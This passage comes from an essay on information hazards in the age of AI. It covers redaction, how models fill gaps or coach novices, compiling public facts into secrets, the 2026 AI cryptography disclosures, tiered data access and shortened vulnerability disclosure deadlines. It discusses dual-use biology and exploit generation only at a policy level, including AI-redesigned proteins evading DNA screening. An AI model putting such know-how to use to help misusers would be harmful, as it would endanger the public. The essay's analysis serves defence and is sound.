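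Parts of such a system already exist. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots and AI now run experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, though the title suggests how much they still rely on people. In work with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a simple laboratory protocol and revise them based on the results, and the protocol became more efficient over several rounds. The experiment had no comparison group and involved no novices, but the model carried out the cycle of trial and correction that people usually learn from a supervisor.

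Automation affects redaction in two opposite ways. A robot needs every step spelled out, so a complete text becomes more valuable and removing details hinders the user more. But a robot can also run many variations with little effort, which makes it easier to find a missing detail by trial and error.

A company that runs experiments for customers can also ask who the customer is and check what the experiment would make, whereas an editor cannot screen a paper's readers this way. This safeguard works only if companies use it, and it does not cover people who buy their own laboratory robots.

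### How skill changes the value of a redaction

The earlier measure compared a reader's chance of success with the redacted paper (p₁) and with the full paper (p₂). Each of these can be split into a part for information and a part for skill. Let a be the chance that the reader works out the missing steps correctly, and s the chance that the reader can carry out a complete method. Then p₂ = s, p₁ = a × s, and the redaction lowers the chance of success by

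p₂ − p₁ = s × (1 − a).

This assumes that the two abilities are independent and that nobody succeeds with a wrong or incomplete method. The values of a and s in the table are made up.

| Reader | Works out the missing steps (a) | Can carry out a full method (s) | Succeeds with redacted paper | Succeeds with full paper | Redaction prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with no model | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
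| Novice whose model fills gaps but cannot coach | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Novice whose model coaches but cannot fill gaps | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Novice whose model does both | 90% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Trained scientist with no model | 60% | 80% | 48% | 80% | 32 points |

When skill is the obstacle, as in the first two rows, redacting a paper makes little difference to novices, and so does a model that restores the missing text. Redaction then mostly hinders trained people. This changes when a model can coach novices. As in the earlier table of invented readers, redaction prevents the most, here 40 points, when the model helps people follow a method but cannot fill its gaps.

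The worrying case is the novice whose model does both. Redaction lowers this novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points, about the same as the 4 points for a novice working alone, but the chance of success with the redacted paper is now 45% instead of 1%.

The 2025 trials place most novices near the top of the table. Hong and colleagues chose standard methods that anyone could look up, yet fewer than 7% of either group completed the core tasks in eight weeks. For these novices, a paragraph missing from a journal was rarely the obstacle. But the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that some of what looked like a low s was really a low a, because people were working from a wrong plan. If so, models that give better advice would help more than the trial implies, even if they never improve anyone's manual skill.

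None of these trials varied the text. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came closest. In one of its task sets, both groups received the published paper behind the problem, but neither received a redacted copy. The trial of harmless methods proposed earlier would compare full and redacted texts, and it could also separate the effect of skill from that of information if the organisers varied who does the handwork. Each novice would choose the materials and write a plan from either the full or the redacted text. Half would carry out the plan themselves, and half would give it to a technician told to follow it exactly and correct nothing.

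If the full text helped only when the technician did the lab work, manual skill would be the obstacle, and redaction would matter little until coaching or automation improved. If the full text also helped novices who did the lab work themselves, missing information would already be holding them back. Giving each group a current model would then show which barrier it lowers. A model that fills gaps would make plans based on the redacted text work as well as those based on the full text, even when the technician carried them out. A model that coaches would bring the novices' own results closer to the technician's. That result would give an editor more reason to cut the methods, provided that the same model could not restore them.

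## Announcements and combinations of harmless facts

A paper's title may reveal that something dangerous can be done even if an editor cuts the methods. Redaction also can't stop someone from combining harmless facts from separate papers into something hazardous, because no single paper contains a passage worth cutting. Readers' limits have provided most of the protection against both risks. Few people who learn that something is possible can work out how to do it, and hardly anyone has time to read a whole literature and notice which facts fit together.

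### A secret made of public facts

Suppose a bakery keeps its recipe for egg-free meringue secret. The allergen label lists chickpeas, a supplier advertises that it supplies the bakery with tinned chickpeas, and an employee posts a photograph of the oven with the dial at 100°C. A rival who sees all three has much of the recipe, although nobody meant to give it away.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had compiled it in a similar way, from publicly available sources. While he was working on it, a congressman sent some of Morland's questions to the Department of Energy, which classified them. The government's lawyers argued that it could restrict even public facts if collecting and connecting them would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

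Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. Few decisions about hazardous publications describe the assumed reader so plainly. Warren also found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, much as the Dutch court later found something new in Fouchier's use of familiar methods.

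Part of the hearing was secret. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but could not tell their clients what they heard.

The government dropped the case that September, during the appeal, after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. *The Progressive* then published the article. Hansen's letter is some evidence that a second amateur could make the same connections. But he had followed the dispute, and the lawsuit had made it clear that Morland was at least partly right. A reader with several plausible accounts learns a lot when the government tries to suppress one of them.

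### Born secret and classification by compilation

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act restricts all information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a government document.

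Classification usually requires an official to decide that a particular piece of information is secret, and the government must own or control that information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, also allows classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that qualifies as secret and that the individual items do not reveal. This restricts people who work with the government's collection, but outsiders can still assemble the same collection from public copies, so it offers little protection once that becomes easy.

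Whether individual items "reveal" a relationship depends on who reads them. Officials can reasonably treat a connection as hidden if only a patient specialist would notice it. If a reader can find it by asking any language model, officials could conclude that the items already reveal it and that classifying the collection is pointless. They could also conclude that they should have withheld one of the items.

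More capable readers can be a reason to release either more information or less. In 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, agreed that an official history could include anything already generally known or deducible. That rule allows more to be released as readers become more capable, because they can deduce more by themselves. But an official worried about compilations has reason to release less, because the next harmless fact may complete a hazardous combination.

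More capable AI readers make the born-secret doctrine much harder to enforce, although it still applies in law however easy the information was to work out. On a literal reading, a model that connected public papers to answer a question could create restricted data that no person had yet seen. If the user ran an open-weight model at home, nobody else would know. The doctrine also covers only nuclear information, and the *Progressive* case ended before a higher court could decide whether the government may apply it to a private citizen's own work.

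### What a model adds by reading everything

Combining public facts has long been an accepted research method. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn numb in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, and a small trial later partly supported the idea.

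The biology preprint server bioRxiv posted more than 52,000 papers in 2024 and 2025. A person reading one abstract a minute would need about 110 eight-hour days to read all the abstracts. A language model can read them in hours, and many copies can work at once. But those papers form about 1.4 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, so the model also has to identify which facts belong together. A hazardous combination might then still need testing, just as Swanson's suggestion needed a trial.

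AI readers therefore remove one obstacle to combining facts, which is the work of finding them. They help most when the user already knows what the combination should do, because the model can then look for the missing parts instead of trying every pair. Lewis and colleagues regard the piece that is hardest to find as the most hazardous. With such a model, that piece is more likely to be a result that nobody has published yet.

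A journal could use the same ability before publication by asking a model what a new paper would add to the existing literature. That would catch combinations that no reviewer has read widely enough to notice. But if the model found a hazardous combination, its report would describe it, so the journal would have to protect the report more carefully than the paper.

### Warning signs in titles and abstracts

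*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) gives an idea of how much potentially sensitive material remains when readers can't see a paper's methods. The team examined the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They searched for keywords, such as the names of pathogens and toxins on official control lists, which left 2,361 papers, and then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

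The model scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered how much sensitive technical detail the abstract gave. It scored every abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A paper was flagged if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion, and 232 of the 1,000 were. At the same rate, about 550 of all 2,361 would be flagged, or 1% of the preprints in the survey.

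A flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. A score of 3 required only partial direct evidence or clear evidence from the context, such as the choice of an experimental model. One of the pandemic criteria was whether the research involved a pathogen that could spread widely among people, which is also true of much vaccine research.

The scores were also unstable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement among the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By the convention they followed, even tentative conclusions need 0.67. GPT-4.1 reached that on eight of the 17 criteria, and its runs agreed least on some of the criteria about technical detail. A second model scored the same 1,000 papers and gave them an average of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The figure of 232 therefore depends heavily on which model did the scoring, and no panel of experts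 has checked it on a large scale.

A comparison group of 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded had an average score of 0.02, so the search probably did not miss much similar material. It could still have missed individual papers that described sensitive work in unusual words.

Sharma and colleagues warn that their survey "does not measure operational capability", the potential for misuse, or the technical barriers to causing harm. They describe a chain in which preprints contain sensitive detail, a language model adapts it for a novice, and laboratory services let the novice act on it. They tested only whether preprints contain such detail.

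They suggest that journals keep abstracts open and restrict detailed methods to readers whose identity has been checked. Every phrase that the survey flagged would then remain public. The proposal is still sensible if the methods contain what a misuser lacks, but the survey did not examine any methods sections, so it cannot establish that they do.

The survey also scored each paper separately, so it provides no evidence on combinations. Researchers could study combinations harmlessly by dividing a new glue recipe among five documents, none of which looks like a recipe, and hiding them among thousands of ordinary papers. One copy of a model would try to make the glue with access to all the documents, and a second copy would try with only the ordinary papers.

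### The news that something can be done

An announcement can change whether people try to get a result. Suppose a research team would have to spend $10 million to search for a result worth $50 million. If it sees a 10% chance of success, the search is worth $5 million on average, less than it would cost, so the team doesn't start. Another laboratory then announces that it has the result, and the team raises its estimate to 50%. The search is now worth $25 million, so the team starts, although it has learned nothing about the method. A second team that already put its chances at 40% would have been searching anyway, so the announcement changes little for it.

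In the earlier measure of hazard, an announcement therefore mainly increases n, the number of people who try. It can also raise their chance of success if it encourages them to persist or indicates where to look. The effect should be largest when the news is surprising and the audience includes capable people who had given up.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

The news that OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography is a recent example of an announcement without a method. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that AI companies had been discussing their progress privately with the US government since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and advises it on protecting its own, learned of the work from at least three companies, and the matter stayed secret for months.

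The public announcements came within a few days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, another official statement denied that there was any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

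The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. According to Anthropic, the two companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

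The announcement was useful to defenders even without the method, because a replacement for the older cryptography already existed. A bank can change its encryption without knowing how an attack works. The flu laboratories of 2012, by contrast, wanted the data itself. Changing the encryption does not protect messages copied beforehand, which remain in the old encryption. But a warning without details was probably the best way to give defenders an advantage here, provided that the news did not help attackers more.

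The announcement must have helped attackers somewhat, because they now know that a search can succeed, and every official reassurance about what is safe narrows that search further. But Caputo and colleagues report that rumours about AI and encryption had peaked the week before, so the announcement probably surprised few people who could act on it.

### Silence about results or a pause in research

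The NSA apparently wanted companies to pause some research as well as be discreet about it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement did not announce a pause.

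The same two people said the NSA is considering further rules. Researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Morland was in a similar position when he could not attend the secret hearing about his own article.

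Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after others have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would therefore leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

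The best reply to Goldwasser is that a pause prevents the theft of results the companies would otherwise have found. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how soon others would find the same results unaided. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap applied to cryptography, and Chinese laboratories were working on the problem, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

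OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Geo News also quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His objection is strongest against an indefinite ban. A delay of a few months could still help if defenders used it to replace their systems, which they are more likely to do after a public warning.

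### Did one laboratory follow the other?

OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, before any public announcement. Some dates can be compared because both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the main algorithm to 16 October, so the model cannot have been following OpenAI's release, although the dates do not settle which laboratory had a refutation first.

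On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means roughly that some algebraic formulas are easy to describe but take enormous numbers of additions and multiplications to compute. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, and both proofs came with versions that a computer could check. OpenAI is unlikely to have started from scratch that morning, so the two discoveries were probably independent. But Anthropic's announcement may well have led OpenAI to publish sooner. An announcement can have this effect without helping a rival discover anything.

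These cases suggest that when one leading laboratory finds a result, another may soon find it too. If so, the first laboratory's silence would keep it from others only briefly. How long depends heavily on the number of rivals. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of finding the result in a given month. A single rival would take ten months on average, but the first of five to find it would take only about two and a half.

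Real laboratories are not independent in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar resources, train their models on much of the same literature and work on many of the same famous problems. A team with a weaker model might take far longer to catch up. People also notice a coincidence more readily than a result that only one laboratory reached, so two striking pairs are a poor guide to how often such coincidences happen.

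The pairs don't support the claim that an announcement alone lets others follow. Supporting it would require a case in which a rival succeeded after hearing the news, without seeing the method, and sooner than it otherwise would have. Researchers did post simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, but by then they could read a complete refutation.

AI agents make a better test possible, because researchers can run the same agent on the same problem many times. They could collect harmless mathematical problems with unpublished solutions and truthfully tell one group of agents, but not another, that a different model had solved them. The news might make agents keep going, since they often stop well before using up their budgets. A third group could get the news and one sentence about the idea behind the solution, to compare the effect of a hint with that of the announcement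 alone. The experiment would not measure how an announcement affects the people who decide whether to pay for a search.

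## Limiting who reads and when

A redacted paper gives everybody the same incomplete text, whether the reader runs a vaccine laboratory or is planning an attack. The main alternative is controlled access, in which readers can apply for the missing parts and somebody checks who they are. An editor can also delay the details until people have had time to protect themselves. A paper that *Science* published in October 2025 used both.

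### The withheld parts of one paper

The paper came from the Microsoft and Twist Bioscience test described earlier, and reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening of DNA orders missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve the screening software, and published the paper only after the improvements were in wide use. Some of the data and code might still have helped someone seeking to misuse the work.

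The team handed the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS divides it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The researcher gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether this is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
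3. An approved researcher signs an agreement tailored to the request, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. IBBIS releases the data.

The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and they name trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. According to Microsoft, this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

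The US government could not set up a controlled-access system for the flu papers in 2012. IBBIS had an easier job because it had to handle only one paper, and the companies that needed the improved software already had it. The material may also be less dangerous than it looks. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University points out that the paper did not consider whether anyone could make the redesigned proteins, and that many may not be feasible. Controlled access at least lets other experts examine the evidence, which outsiders could not do at first in the botulinum toxin case.

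Anyone who has not passed the check can read only the redacted paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee approves 80% of honest research groups and mistakenly approves 5% of misusers. In an earlier example, an honest group had a 60% chance of repeating a result from the full text and a 20% chance from the redacted one. Controlled access raises the average honest group's chance from 20% to 52%. A misuser without an AI model had a 10% chance with the full text and 2% with the redacted one, and controlled access makes the average 2.4%. But a misuser who can fill the gaps with a model already had a 9% chance with the redacted text, and controlled access barely changes that.

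Controlled access undoes much of the harm that redaction does to honest research, but it doesn't directly make the redacted steps any harder for a model to restore. It can help indirectly, because an editor who knows that honest readers can get the full text can cut more from the public version, including results that a misuser could use to check a model's guesses.

### Biosecurity data levels

The most detailed recent proposal for controlled access in biology covers datasets rather than papers. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues set it out in *Science* in February 2026, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by several of the same people, explains how it would work. The proposal sorts data on viruses into five biosecurity data levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The level names are modeled on those of laboratory safety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

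| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern. Almost all biological data belong here | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Logs of use, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
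| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | Secure computing environment, decoy data |
| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Users screened in advance | The same, with stricter identity checks such as facial recognition |

At the top two levels, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment". Scientists would send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already does this with health records. For the most hazardous data, users could train a model inside the environment but could not take its parameters out.

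The proposal focuses on data because a model can often predict a missing line of a protocol from similar protocols, but can much less easily predict thousands of unpublished measurements. Producing such measurements takes expertise and an expensive laboratory, while computing power and programming skill are now easy to obtain. Jassi Pannu explains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the worry is models trained on DNA, rather than the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers have left virus data out of their models' training, but other people can still add it if it is freely available online.

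The levels would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, who spoke for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) at the National Academies workshop, argues that trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on the data. Most of the data needed to train future biological models do not exist yet, so there is still time to decide how to share them.

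The scheme assumes that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour are the most useful for misuse. That is plausible, because living things are too complicated for such behaviour to be predicted reliably from genes alone. However, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from data at the less restricted levels, the strictest controls will be on the wrong datasets. Researchers could test this on harmless traits by training otherwise identical models with and without a dataset and comparing what they can predict.

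### Who pays and who decides

At the workshop, Yassif said managed access would cost a lot of money, which independent academics and small start-ups do not have, and she appealed to government funders for help (National Academies proceedings). Secure environments are particularly expensive if scientists train large models in them. Under the data-level proposal, the US Congress would pay to build a shared platform, and usage fees could support it afterwards. Those fees could exclude poor laboratories that pass every check but cannot afford the computing time.

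Poorer laboratories may also find the checks harder to pass. A committee can verify a well-known university in minutes but may know nothing about a small institute in another country. At the workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. They could point out, for example, that an applicant without a well-known employer needs another way to prove good faith.

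*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, raises a more practical objection. Universities produce most biological AI models, and they promote people for publishing papers and open software. Most promotion committees would give little credit for a carefully restricted release, and the researcher would have to keep the service that provides access running for years.

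Controlled access could benefit the scientists it restricts. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data are scattered among incompatible systems and that a managed framework could make them easier to use. A laboratory that loses unrestricted downloads might gain cleaner data in a standard format, but only if somebody also funds the cleaning and formatting.

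The question of who decides is harder to settle with money. NIH committees already control access to human genetic data, but they can take months to answer, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with precise rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Its rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The board's independence would address the conflict of interest when a funder judges its own projects. Other countries would need similar rules, because a dataset published openly in one country can be downloaded from any other.

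Restrictions could also do serious harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how they would have affected the response in January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January, and vaccine designers were using data on how the virus enters cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen into the top two levels. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but that January a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how large the outbreak would become. A safer rule might lift the restrictions automatically when a new human disease appears and require the panel to justify restoring them.

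### When a repair reveals the flaw

Software companies have the most experience with delayed publication. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. Under its 2021 policy, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gave makers 90 days to produce a repair, plus 30 days for users to install it.

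The extra 30 days helped only if attackers could not quickly work out the flaw from the patch. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions knows where to look. Experienced people used to need days to turn that comparison into a working attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand did it in half an hour with a language model. That time is not typical, because Anand has more than ten years' experience and chose the case to argue that the usual deadlines are obsolete.

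Even so, cutting the time attackers need from days to minutes matters a great deal to people who are slow to update. Suppose 10% of the users who haven't yet installed a patch do so each day. If attackers need ten days to work out the flaw, 35% of users are still exposed when the attacks begin, compared with nearly all users if attackers need half an hour.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days. She considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears, so withholding the details afterwards may give users a false sense of safety. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, usually whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. A company that repairs a flaw early gives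 its users more time to install the patch before the details come out.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut its own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports in January 2027. It will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. The two policies therefore differ on whether to withhold an explanation once the patch is public. If Silvanovich is right, the wait hinders only attackers who lack a capable model or don't think to use one. There may be many of them, and waiting does little harm to users, who can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works.

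Both organisations also say that somebody else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the delay. Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same serious flaw in an online shop. In another case described by The Decoder, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but within hours other people who had found the same type of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

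A simple calculation shows why this favours shorter deadlines. If outsiders have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the chance that they find it within 90 days is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance rises to about 60% within 90 days and 26% within 30. Secrecy is then much less valuable, but publishing the flaw before the repair is ready still makes its discovery certain.

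For that reason, software makers asked Project Zero to shorten its deadline gradually. They also warned that engineers might repair flaws that had a deadline before more dangerous flaws that had none, or might give up on deadlines they could not meet. Some repairs will always take longer. Anthropic will negotiate deadlines for flaws in critical infrastructure and shared technical standards, and Project Zero has made rare exceptions for flaws in hardware.

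### More flaws than repairs

The figures for 2026 suggest that repair is now slower than discovery and that attackers use few of the flaws found. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by 9 November. That was about 0.5% of all flaws published that year, which implies a total of very roughly 90,000. VulnCheck knew of attacks that used two of the 442.

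That is only partly reassuring. If other flaws are similar, the alarming cases above are unusual. But two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and attackers may still exploit more of the 442. Even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of flaws, doubling the number discovered would double the number exploited.

Anthropic's public ledger shows how slowly repairs can follow discoveries. Since April, the company's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had reported thousands of flaws but led to only 217 repairs in seven months. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

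These numbers understate the repair effort. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 reported flaws in open-source projects. That is nearly three times the ledger's figure, but still only about one confirmed patch for every eight reported flaws.

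By 2 November outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the project's candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so false alarms do not explain the backlog. But more than 31,000 candidates were still waiting for review. Some of the people who would have to make the repairs are volunteers, and a shorter deadline does not give them more time.

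Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes reports of serious flaws that are already past its 90-day limit. It also tries to supply a patch or another remedy with each report, and agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. That help probably matters more than the deadline, because a short delay protects users only if someone fixes the flaw in time.

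### Hazards with no patch

The same reasoning explains why delay suited the *Science* paper. The weakness was in screening software, so engineers could write an improvement and send it to the companies that needed it. Few biological hazards are like this. A vaccine against a new virus, if scientists can make one at all, has to be developed, tested and then given to people one at a time.

Biological attacks are usually slower than software attacks because they require laboratory work. A software attack can begin within a day of publication and run against thousands of computers at once. Delaying publication in biology may therefore be useful even if the defence takes months, provided that somebody is working on that defence.

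Delaying a paper may achieve nothing or even do harm if nobody is developing a countermeasure in the meantime. Suppose an editor holds back a paper for two years while the freely available models improve. When the paper appears, its readers can do more with it than they could have at the start, and the public is no better protected. An editor who delays a paper should therefore say which countermeasure the delay is for and set a date for checking its progress. When no countermeasure is likely, the editor must choose between long-term controlled access and not publishing the details.

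### When an approved reader uses a model

Even a committee that checks a scientist carefully may not know what will happen to the text it sends. Many scientists now use language models to summarise papers and write code. If an approved reader pastes the withheld methods into a commercial chatbot, a copy goes to another company, which may store it or, depending on the terms, use it for training. The reader may not think of this as passing the material on. Microsoft says the IBBIS agreements include non-disclosure terms but does not say whether these cover AI tools, as they would need to.

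Running an open-weight model on a private computer avoids sending the text to another company. But if the reader trains the model on restricted data and then shares the model, other people could benefit from the data without applying for access. Hidden marks in the original files might not help trace the leak, because even ordinary editing can remove them.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose each approved reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, by malice or by carelessness with an AI tool. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10% with 10 readers and 63% with 100. A scheme can keep its list of readers short for one specialised paper, but not for a dataset that hundreds of laboratories need.

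A model also makes the approved reader more capable. The committee may have approved a student because it judged that he or she could do little with the dataset alone, but the student can then ask a model to explain it. Reviewers could ask which AI tools an applicant plans to use and assess the applicant and the tools together. They would still miss an applicant who lies, and no check of identity and employer would have stopped a trusted insider like Bruce Ivins.

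Some AI developers have begun to check their users as well. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions such programmes for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that developers of biological tools should check customers rather than rely on filters, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly matches the strictness of the check to the risk of the tool.

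A body such as IBBIS could require readers to use the withheld text only with a model whose provider has also approved those readers. But if both organisations rely on the same university email address and letter of support, someone who fools one will probably fool the other. The provider's check adds more protection if it covers behaviour, such as a sudden change in what the user asks.

The trusted research environment gives stronger protection because the text never reaches the reader's own computer. An honest scientist would still want AI help there, and the environment has no incoming internet connection, so the operator could install an open-weight model inside and delete any version trained on the restricted data when the project ends. The scientist could still remember a short method and type it into another model at home, so the environment protects a large dataset much better than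 a single missing step.

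## Limiting what models learn and answer

A committee can check who receives a hazardous text, but it has little say over which AI model the reader uses to understand it. The model's developer can limit how much the model helps, either by removing hazardous material from the training data instead of from the paper, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. The paper can then stay complete for honest readers, though they may lose some of the model's help with it.

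Filtering a text out of a model's training data stops the model from recalling it, but not from using a copy that it finds or is given. Suppose a developer filters out the bakery's meringue recipe. A child who asks the model for the oven temperature may now get a poor answer. But if the complete recipe is in print, the child can photograph the page and ask the model to explain it, or a model with a search tool can find the page itself. The model can follow the recipe because it learned to read from millions of other texts.

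### Training a model without hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training language models from scratch, some on complete data and some on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms common in dual-use biology. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to keep flagged documents about ordinary biology, and discarded only 5% in that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

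The team measured hazardous knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects. One sample question is about which mutations appeared when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the kind of detail that US officials wanted to cut in 2011. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side.

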